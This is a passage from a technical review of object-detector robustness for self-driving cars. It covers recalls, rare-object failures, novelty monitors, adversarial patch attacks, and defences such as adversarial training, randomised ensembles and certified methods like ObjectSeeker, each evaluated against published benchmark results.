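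A recall of Waymo's driverless taxis shows that a vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed but did not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. This is a planning failure, and a better detector would not fix it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

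NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus but moved off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars had recognised the bus well enough to respond, which suggests a planning fault, although they could also have misread the lights afterward.

A third Waymo recall involved both kinds of failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes a passage about six events in April 2026 that involved recognition failures. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system.

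### How an unknown object becomes background

During training, a detector learns to tell whether each candidate box contains an object or only background, as *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) explains. A common way to train the class scores is to minimise this loss:

$$L=-\sum_{i,c}\big[y_{ic}\log s_{ic}+(1-y_{ic})\log(1-s_{ic})\big]$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score of candidate *i* for class *c*. The label $y_{ic}$ is 1 if annotators marked an object of that class there, and 0 otherwise.

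Suppose a training image shows a mattress on the road, but the class list has no entry for mattresses. The annotators leave it unmarked, so it is labelled 0 for every class, like bare tarmac. If the detector gives the mattress a score of 0.4 for "vehicle", training lowers that score, and the detector learns to treat the mattress as background.

Focal loss, which some detectors use, can strengthen the effect because it gives hard examples more weight. For background candidates, it multiplies the loss by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the candidate's score and $\gamma$ is often 2. With $\gamma = 2$, the multiplier for a mattress with a score of 0.4 is 1,600 times that for a patch of tarmac with a score of 0.01.

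If mattresses never appear in the training images, training neither raises nor lowers the scores the detector gives them. The detector might report a mattress as a car or leave it off the object list.

Open-vocabulary detectors such as YOLO-World and Grounding DINO accept class names as text, so a developer can add "mattress" without retraining. But the developer still has to think of mattresses in advance or rely on a general term such as "obstacle" to cover them.

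### Tests with bad weather and strange objects

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog to standard test images. Detectors kept only about 30% to 60% of their original performance. Training on images repainted in artistic styles, which have different textures but mostly the same shapes, made the detectors substantially more robust. This supports the idea that reliance on texture contributes to the weakness. The detectors tested are now old, and artificial fog only approximates real fog.

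Unfamiliar objects caused a much larger drop. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real road scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of at most 12.8%. Average recall includes strict IoU thresholds, so the detectors did not necessarily overlook 87% of the objects. A detector designed to find unknown objects also failed to find them reliably. Newer models trained on broader data may do better.

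The term "corner case" can also refer to ordinary vehicles that behave dangerously. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in simulated traffic where a nearby car followed the path that best combined realism, smooth motion and an early collision with the tested vehicle. Both models' driving scores fell sharply. Such tests mainly challenge prediction and planning, so a good score would be little evidence that a model can detect an unfamiliar object such as a mattress.

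### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives each image or detected object a novelty score *u* and raises an alarm when *u* exceeds a threshold τ. The score can be as simple as one minus the detector's highest class score. Other monitors measure how far the network's internal features are from those of the training images. After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down or warn a driver.

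Developers choose τ using ordinary driving data, so that familiar scenes rarely cause an alarm. The difficulty is that a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour at 30 frames per second. Imagine that novelty scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for familiar frames and 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar frame then scores higher than a familiar one 92% of the time, which sounds good, but the monitor performs poorly at a tolerable false-alarm rate:

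| Threshold τ | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar frames detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5,400 | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1,080 | 37% |
| 3.09 | 108 | 14% |
| 4.28 | 1 | 1% |

Combining frames can improve these figures, but only partly, because errors tend to persist from frame to frame, and it delays the alarm.

In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested monitors that judge whether each detected object is familiar. They trained a detector on driving images, then showed it everyday photographs of objects from other classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar objects, a monitor based on the detector's confidence also accepted about 81% of the unfamiliar ones. Their own method, which trains the detector with artificial outliers, accepted about 44%.

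Even these results favour the monitors, because they cover only objects that the detector had boxed. If the detector treats a mattress as background, a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to score. Monitors that score the whole image avoid this problem, but a small object on an otherwise ordinary street may barely change the score.

Since 2021, when it began switching to cameras alone, Tesla has used a monitor that is supposed to detect when conditions degrade the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes.

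An alert that arrives too late can be as useless as no alert. In July 2026, with the investigation still open, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which conditions the monitor can't recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

Unnecessary braking has caused the regulator less concern. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. This suggests that the false alarms in those cars were less dangerous than many people feared. Designers may therefore have some room to make emergency braking more sensitive, though the closure does not show that a car could safely brake hard several times an hour.

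### Does robustness to attacks help with rare scenes?

Most experiments that measured robustness to both attacks and natural changes used image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural changes, such as those in a newly collected set of photographs. Larger and more varied training data helped in several cases but did not come close to eliminating the loss of accuracy.

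In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and low contrast. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, whereas fog changes the broad patterns.

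Detectors may behave in the same way, but the evidence is limited. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, YOLOv3 withstood random noise better than Faster R-CNN, but its performance fell slightly more under the TOG attack. A team choosing between them by noise resistance would have picked the detector that was slightly more vulnerable to the attack.

There is even less evidence about whether training for rare scenes protects a detector from attacks. High ordinary accuracy doesn't protect it, as the attention attack on the billion-parameter detector showed. But this is only indirect evidence, because ordinary accuracy doesn't measure performance on rare scenes.

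For now, manufacturers have to test for attacks and rare scenes separately. A computer can generate attacks, but testers have to find or stage a scene such as a semitrailer blocking the road at dawn, and rarer failures take more driving to find.

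## Hardening detectors and the tools for testing them

Developers can harden a detector by training it on attacked images, removing adversarial patches from images before it processes them, limiting how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input, or running several randomised versions at once. Each approach makes some published attacks much weaker, but far fewer results come from adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

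### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case error instead of the average error. If θ stands for the network's weights and δ for a change to the image within the attacker's budget *r*, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack such as PGD on the current network to approximate the inner maximum. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked images. Because the weights have changed, the next batch needs new attacks.

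A detector's loss has separate parts for class and box, and the change that does most harm to one may do little to the other. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes a method called MTD that computes one attack for each part:

$$x_{\text{cls}} = P\big(\tilde{x}+r\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{cls}}\big),\qquad x_{\text{box}} = P\big(\tilde{x}+r\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{box}}\big)$$

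Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image with a little random noise added, and *P* brings the result back within the budget. MTD trains on whichever of the two images gives the higher total loss. A later version for YOLO adds a third candidate, which attacks the detector's estimate of whether a box contains an object.

The main drawback of MTD is lower accuracy on normal images. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) applied MTD to SSD, an older one-stage detector, and SSD's mAP on clean photographs fell from 78.7 to 64.1. Under an attack designed to hide objects, the retrained detector scored 33.1, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary one. Training takes longer, but the finished detector runs at the same speed because only its weights have changed.

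How much robustness a detector gains from adversarial training depends on the attacks in its training set. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images from several attacks and tested each version against the other attacks. The table gives the detector's mAP for two of the attacks: OSFD, which disrupts the network's internal features, and EBAD, which makes the detector mislabel objects.

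| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | OSFD | Strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on a mixture of both attacks protected the detector from each almost as well as training on that attack alone, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three points. Mixing clean images in with the attacked ones weakened the defense much more than it improved clean accuracy. With another attack, CAA, cutting the attacked share of the training set from 100% to 25% recovered about two points on clean images, but the score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

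These results probably overstate the protection, because Winter and colleagues seem to have made the test images with the original detector instead of attacking each retrained one directly, as an adaptive attacker would. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised the score against a mild version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute this to training images that better matched the test set, but the attack may also have transferred poorly to the new weights.

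*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to physical attacks. It places a patch at a random point inside each labelled box, since a fixed position would reveal the box's location. It divides the patch into small squares and makes strong changes only in the half of the squares where the detector's error is most sensitive to them. It also makes faint changes, of at most 4 levels out of 255, across the whole image.

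The faint changes are meant to protect against adversarial clothing, which covers much more of a person than a patch does. Doubling the size of the training patches instead made the detector considerably less robust, perhaps because a large patch can cover the whole object.

In adaptive tests, a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT detected people with an AP of 60.2 under one clothing attack and 56.4 under another. The first result was a 29.7% improvement on the best earlier defence. PBCAT took about as long as standard training because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector's weights.

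### Finding and removing patches

A patch-removal defence searches the image for a suspicious region, covers or repairs it, and passes the result to an unchanged detector. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between pixels, Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a network trained to outline patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ from normal images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for people under hiding attacks was 30.7. NutNet raised it to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per image, or about 14 frames a second. PAD reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image. SAC was the fastest at 44 milliseconds but reached only 60.9 on average and 20.6 in its worst case.

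NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected detectors best, with the lowest attack success rate despite being only average at locating patches. A team that chooses a defence by how well it outlines patches could therefore pick one that protects detectors less well.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of patch under different lighting, distances and angles. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. A car has roughly this view when it approaches a sign or a pedestrian facing the road.

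Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences, though those with complex or randomised models resisted them relatively well. An attacker who knows that LGS detects abrupt changes can make a smooth patch. Wu and colleagues tested a smooth version of SysAdv, the stop-sign attack designed around a whole vehicle. It succeeded slightly more often with LGS (41.4% of images) than without a defence (37.5%).

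Adversarial clothing is hard to defend against because the pattern covers most of the person, and removing it may also remove the evidence that a person is there. One set of clothes defeated several defences in physical tests, according to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025).

*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to redraw patches as harmless content instead of removing them. It reports strong results against adaptive attacks. However, redrawing an image can be slow, and a generated background where an object used to be would not help a safety layer.

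### Limiting the network's sensitivity

LipSSD builds robustness into the network's structure, without using any attacks in training. A network *g* has a Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The double bars mean the size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 could together stretch it by a factor of almost 58. Ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot stretch it at all.

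Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD from layers of the second type. They made the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, so each layer behaves much like a rotation and neither amplifies nor shrinks the signal. One standard layer in the middle has a constant of 3. The part that calculates box coordinates has no limit, so the constraint covers only the class scores.

A looser version, SLipSSD, allows a larger constant in exchange for better accuracy. The table shows mAP on clean images and under two white-box attacks on KITTI (street scenes), LARD (airport runways seen from an approaching aircraft) and Pascal VOC (everyday photographs).

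| Dataset and attack budget | Detector | Clean | Attack on boxes | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 | 47.7 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |

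On KITTI, LipSSD gained robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes to KITTI's three, it lost 22 points on clean images. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD, but it runs just as fast once trained.

LipSSD has no separate filter or secret that an adaptive attacker could bypass, so a white-box attack on the network itself is already close to an adaptive one. The attacks ran for 40 to 100 steps, which is a reasonable effort, but their budgets were tiny. A KITTI image at the resolution used here has about 3.1 million colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a budget of 1 changes each value by about 0.14 on the equivalent 0-to-255 scale. Changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by half the colour range would take a budget of about 43, so these results provide very little evidence about printed patches.

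Combining the constraint with adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training. With a budget of 5 on Pascal VOC, SLipSSD trained with MTD scored 53.7 under a mislabelling attack, compared with 38.4 for SSD trained the same way. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against the two attacks used in training. The approach is not yet available for transformer detectors because limiting the sensitivity of attention is still an open problem.

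### AdROD's randomised detectors

AdROD runs a group of detectors whose weights change with every frame, so an attacker can't know in advance which detectors a patch will face. Wu and colleagues start with an ordinary YOLOv5-small model and use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn random noise into changes to the model's weights.

Generating complete sets of weights would require a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD instead generates two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each layer it changes, and adds their product to the layer's original weights Θ:

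$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With four columns in *B* and four rows in *A*, the hypernetwork produces only 2,048 numbers for that layer. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Training penalizes the hypernetwork for producing detectors with similar weights.

Different weights alone lowered the success rate of SysAdv on stop signs only from 72.8% to 61.3%. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, in an order set by the same random noise. Each detector learns to detect objects in its own shuffled version of the image, while the shuffling breaks up the patch. Together, the two changes lowered the success rate to 19.5%.

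#### Disagreement as a signal

If a system keeps every box that any of ten detectors reports, it recovers many hidden objects but also keeps all the detectors' false alarms. In the tests, this lowered mAP on clean images from 56.2 to 42.4. A higher confidence threshold would remove the false alarms, but also the objects that the patch had nearly hidden.

AdROD distinguishes hidden objects from ordinary false alarms by measuring how much the ten detectors disagree. A patch usually fools some of them but not others, so their scores for the hidden object vary widely. Their scores for an ordinary false alarm tend to be more consistent. The always-on version, AdROD-I, keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus weaker boxes at the ten points in the image where the detectors disagree most. It then merges these boxes with the original detector's output. This restored mAP on clean images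 to 54.1 without making the attack more successful.

The table compares AdROD-I with other defences on the same YOLO model. The last three columns give attack success rates for SysAdv on stop signs, a square patch on people and a fixed patch on cars.

| Defence | Clean mAP | Time per image | Stop sign | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1× | 72.8% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
| LGS | 47.2 | 1.1× | 52.1% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
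| SAC | 55.8 | 5.6× | 72.8% | 12.4% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9 | 1× | 19.0% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD-I | 54.1 | 13.1× | 19.5% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training worked well for the object it covered but made the detector slightly more vulnerable to the patch on people. SAC blocked most square patches on people but had no effect on the stop-sign attack. Only AdROD-I worked well on all three, even though its training used no attacked images.

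#### The cost in speed

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots, the ordinary detector processes 66.9 frames a second. AdROD-I processes 5.4 with ten models running continuously. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 centimetres between frames at 66.9 frames a second, and about 2.6 metres at 5.4.

AdROD-II saves time by running the extra models only when needed. A tracker follows the objects that the original detector finds. If one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until it finds the object again. It averaged 13.9 frames a second during an attack. With the extra models off, it adds only about 3% to the processing time. Wu and colleagues report 68.7 frames a second with them off, which is faster than the undefended detector, presumably because of variation between measurements.

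The average depends on finding the object quickly. If none of the ten models finds it, AdROD-II does as much work as AdROD-I, and the frame rate falls to about 5 until the system stops searching and issues a warning. A strong patch could therefore both hide an object and slow the detector down.

AdROD-II also can't respond to an object that it never detected in the first place. Neither version protects against appearing attacks.

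#### Results on the road and in simulation

Wu and colleagues attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

The defence worked less well in a third-party vehicle security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II.

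The closed-loop tests used OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. At 40 km/h, even a slightly weakened patch made the undefended car miss more than half of its stops. With AdROD-I, the car never missed a stop from 20 to 40 km/h. With AdROD-II, it occasionally missed one at 40 km/h because it passed the sign before the tracker had enough frames.

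These simulations ran perception 20 times a second, nearly four times as fast as AdROD-I runs on the embedded computer. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated them at lower rates, and AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h with 5 to 10 updates a second. A stop sign is visible for many frames and doesn't move, so AdROD-I may not do as well with a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

### Is hidden randomness a sound basis for security?

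Wu and colleagues follow a standard principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. In AdROD, the random noise serves as the key. The comparison is only partly convincing, because reading an encrypted message requires the right key, while hiding a stop sign requires only a patch that works for most keys.

Attackers already use expectation over transformation to cope with unknown angles and lighting. An attacker who has the hypernetwork can add the unknown noise *z* to the same average:

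$$p^*=\arg\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,z}\big[L_{\text{hide}}(f_z,x')\big]$$

The defence then depends on how differently the generated detectors $f_z$ behave and, as with successive camera frames, most of all on whether they fail independently. A patch that fools each of ten detectors 80% of the time fools all ten only 11% of the time if their failures are independent, but 80% of the time if they always fail together. AdROD's detectors share the same original weights and hypernetwork, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

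Wu and colleagues tested this attack by optimising a patch against the original detector and a sample of generated ones. The attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, a good result for the defence. Another attack, which also tried to make the detectors agree with one another, did worse.

A better attack may exist. Patches optimised against two generated detectors were more successful than patches optimised against ten, although ten represent the defence more accurately. Wu and colleagues conclude that a patch is harder to find when it must fool more detectors. But the ten-detector patches were also much weaker against the original, undefended model, at 22.2% compared with 62.1%, so the search may have stopped too early. An attacker with more computing time could continue it.

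Randomness therefore seems useful as an extra layer of protection, and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues also suggests this. But it is weak support for a safety claim. The thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated also had encouraging test results, and Wu and colleagues ran all of AdROD's adaptive attacks themselves. A safety claim would need an attack success rate measured by an independent team with unrestricted access to the hypernetwork.

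### Defences tested on OpenPilot and YOLO

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on Supercombo, a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Supercombo is part of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system used on real cars. The strongest attack, Auto-PGD, changed pixels on the car ahead and added an average of 34.5 metres to the estimate when that car was within 20 metres.

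The table shows the average error under this attack. Positive errors make the car ahead seem too far away, which is the dangerous direction.

| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | None |
| Median blurring | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | None |
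| Repair with a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

Adversarial training offered the best balance, but as a side effect, the retrained model underestimated the distance to cars 60–80 metres away by an average of 43 metres when images contained ordinary random noise. This error could cause needless braking. Even the best short-range results had an average error of about 5 metres, ten times the half-metre bound in the earlier braking example.

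Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8 on stop signs. Training on one type of attack sometimes made another more effective. After training on images from RP2, a sticker attack, the detector's mAP under the simple FGSM attack was 40.8, compared with 72.7 before any adversarial training. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar internal features to different versions of the same image, helped only modestly. Diffusion repair kept mAP above 93 under every attack, but it is far too slow for driving.

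The stop-sign results should be treated with some caution. Auto-PGD, normally a powerful attack, left YOLOv8 with an mAP of 95.1, while random noise lowered it to 70.5. An optimised attack should do more damage than noise, so this one probably wasn't working properly. Also, Chen and colleagues used attack images made in advance in the adversarial-training tests, so they did not measure how the retrained models would cope with an adaptive attacker.

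### Tools for testing a detector

Teams can test their own detectors with existing software and datasets. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. Armory, developed for a US military research programme, uses the toolbox to run repeatable evaluations. Winter and colleagues built their benchmark on MMDetection, a collection of detectors. APDE, Apricot and GAP are datasets of images that already contain patches.

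| Tool | What it tests | Supports detectors? | Maintained in 2026? | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Digital attacks and patches on a chosen model | Yes | Unconfirmed | Resistance to an attack designed for the team's own defence |
| Armory | Combinations of attacks and defences under fixed settings | Yes | Unconfirmed | Safe behaviour of the whole vehicle |
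| MMDetection, with the benchmark by Winter and colleagues | Whole-image attacks on seven detectors | Yes | In use in 2026; upkeep unconfirmed | Resistance to patches, which the benchmark leaves out |
| APDE | 94 types of patch in 94,000 images | Yes, with patches made against 11 detectors | Released in 2025, with a promise of additions | Resistance to a new patch made against the team's own model |
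| Apricot and GAP | 60 types of patch in 1,011 images, and 25 types in 9,266 | Yes | Fixed datasets; upkeep unconfirmed | The same as for APDE |
| CARLA with OpenCDA | The effect of an attack on a simulated car's driving | Yes | In use in 2026; upkeep unconfirmed | The effect of real printing, cameras and light |

Attack code needs maintenance because old code may not run on new detectors. According to Winter and colleagues, most published attacks rely on older software, including early versions of MMDetection, that lacks modern detectors such as DINO. A team might then test an older model that the code supports and assume the result also applies to a newer one.

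Small technical differences can also make a detector look robust. The TOG attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the version of the model it was written for, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on MMDetection's version. An attack on DETR reduced mAP to 13.2, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6. A team should therefore confirm that an attack works on its undefended detector, using the same image processing as the vehicle, before crediting a defence with stopping the attack.

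Measured robustness also depends on the choice of score. Winter and colleagues calculate a version of AP that ignores class labels and measures only whether the detector finds the objects. Under a medium-strength EBAD attack, YOLOv3's ordinary mAP fell from 75.8 to 19.3, but its label-free score fell only from 79.6 to 64.1, because the detector still found most of the objects but mislabeled them. Under OSFD, the label-free score fell to 5.2, which would leave even a safety layer that ignores labels with almost no usable detections.

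## Guarantees that can be proved for a detector

Testing a defence shows how well it works against the attacks someone has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Existing proofs for object detectors apply only to a minority of objects, to very small changes in the image or to very small networks, and few limit the error in an object's distance.

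### Running the detector on half of the image

ObjectSeeker, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, protects against a single adversarial patch meant to hide an object. A patch can't influence a detector that never receives its pixels, but the defender doesn't know the patch's position, size or shape. ObjectSeeker therefore blanks out many different parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on what remains.

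ObjectSeeker draws *k* evenly spaced vertical lines and *k* horizontal ones. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the detector runs on each part with the other blanked out. That makes 4*k* runs, or 120 with the default *k* = 30, plus one run on the full image.

If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch is on one side of it, and the detector's output on the other side is exactly what it would have been without the attack. To prevent this, a patch would have to cross all 60 lines, so it would have to cover almost the full width and height of the image.

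The patch-free half must also show enough of the object for the detector to recognise it. If the patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, a vertical line between them leaves the whole pedestrian visible. But if the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, the detector has to recognise a person from only the head, the legs or a strip down one side.

### When ObjectSeeker certifies an object

The 120 runs can produce many boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker removes duplicates using intersection over area (IoA), the share of one box that another box covers:

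$$\mathrm{IoA}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

It deletes a box from a half-image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than τ = 60% of it. It then merges each group of remaining boxes into one box and adds the merged boxes to those from the full image.

The deletion step gives an attacker an opening. The patch is visible in the full image, so the attacker may be able to create a fake box there that deletes a correct one. But a fake box can delete a correct box *m* only by covering more than 60% of it, and it then usually covers part of the object as well. If *g* is the hand-labelled box, the fake box covers more than this share of the object:

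$$\frac{\tau|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

Here $|m\setminus g|$ is the area of *m* outside *g*. ObjectSeeker certifies the object if, for every possible patch position, at least one patch-free half yields a box for which this share exceeds a threshold *T*.

Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector finds only the upper half, a box of 100 by 100. The formula gives 0.6 × 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.3. The final list will therefore contain a "pedestrian" box that covers at least 30% of the person, whatever pattern the attacker prints on a patch in that position. Merging can enlarge this box but can't shrink it.

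### Certified recall, and the comparison with DetectorGuard

Certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set that pass this check. The only earlier certified defence against hiding patches was *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021). It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates, for each location, whether any object is there. Each feature in the second network depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are *r* pixels wide and *s* pixels apart, a patch *p* pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉ features in each direction. With *p* = 32, *r* = 33 and *s* = 8, the limit is eight features.

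DetectorGuard limits the influence of those few features. If the second network finds an object that no box accounts for, the system raises an alert. It therefore guarantees either a box on part of a certified object or an alert.

The table gives certified recall on Pascal VOC and COCO for a square patch covering 1% of the image, with *T* = 0, so a box covering any part of the object counts as a detection. YOLOR and Swin are the ordinary detectors that each defence is built on.

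| Images and detector | Defence | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| | DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| COCO, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
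| COCO, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 37.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| | DetectorGuard | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

These figures don't account for class labels, which DetectorGuard doesn't protect. Requiring the right class lowers ObjectSeeker's figures by another 2.5 to 4.4 points. Xiang and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that the detectors found 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects without an attack, so no defence could certify more than that.

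The last column matters most for stickers on stop signs and patterns on clothing, and the best result there is only about 27%. An attacker may not be able to hide the other 73%, because the proof covers attackers who can set every pixel in the patch to any value, which a printer can't do, and an object that fails the check may still be detected under every attack in practice.

Larger patches, up to 10% of the image, hardly change the results when they don't touch the object. When they touch it, certified recall falls steadily as patch size increases. Recall also falls if the box has to cover a substantial part of the object, because the attacker can place the patch in the middle.

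ObjectSeeker reduces accuracy only slightly. With YOLOR on VOC, AP without an attack fell from 94.3 to 92.9. It needs a lot of computing power, though Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second by using eight graphics processors and other optimisations. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as an ordinary detector, but with YOLOR it raised false alerts on 5.2% of unattacked VOC images. At 30 frames a second, that would be about three false alerts every two seconds, far too many for a safety layer that brakes on each one.

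Two patches are much harder to defend against than one. On 200 VOC images, Xiang and colleagues tested blanking out two regions at once against two patches of half the original size. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object but only 5.1% for patches on it. These figures aren't fully proved, because the calculation checked only a sample of patch positions.

Certification also requires the object's hand-labelled bounding box and a specified patch size, so researchers do it in the laboratory. A car running ObjectSeeker cannot determine whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian ahead.

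### Progress since 2022

Newer certified defences against patches mostly address tasks simpler than detection. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies which kinds of object appear in an image by treating each kind as a separate yes-or-no question. A certified "pedestrian" label has no box, so a safety layer can't use it to determine whether the person is in the lane. *CertMask* (2025) makes masking more accurate with less computation, but its results are for classification, and it leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

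No later defence seems to have improved on ObjectSeeker's certified recall for boxes. Zheng and colleagues ruled out certified defences as a practical answer to varied patches because they are limited by a predefined patch size and number. Lébé and colleagues wrote in 2026 that certified defences for detection were still at an early stage. They attributed the difficulty to matching boxes by overlap, removing duplicates and calculating coordinates, which classifiers don't do.

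### Median smoothing

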